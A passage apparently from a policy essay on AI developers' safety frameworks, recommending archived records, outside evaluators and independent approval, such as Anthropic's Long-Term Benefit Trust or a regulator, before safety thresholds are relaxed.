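- its estimate of the added risk, with any dissent from staff or reviewers
- the evidence that would reverse the decision, and the date of the next check

For goals, the holder should keep an archive with the original wording and dates, as Anthropic does, and have someone else grade the results. For delays, it should tell an outside evaluator the planned start date when it makes the plan. The evaluator can later confirm that the date moved, without publishing commercial secrets.

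#### 5. Get agreement from someone the threshold doesn't bind

Managers should be free to stop without outside approval. The other choices relax the threshold, and the people who benefit from relaxing it shouldn't be the only ones to approve it. An independent evaluator could confirm that the conditions for an exception exist. Replacing or lowering a threshold lasts longer than an exception, so it should need approval from a body with the power to refuse.

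When a threshold guards against a public danger, the natural body to approve relaxing it is a regulator that answers to a legislature, but no regulator currently has that power over the text of an AI developer's framework. Until one does, Anthropic could require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent to any relaxation, and other developers could give the same power to a board committee whose members hold no shares. Developers should also publish each proposed change at least 30 days before it takes effect.
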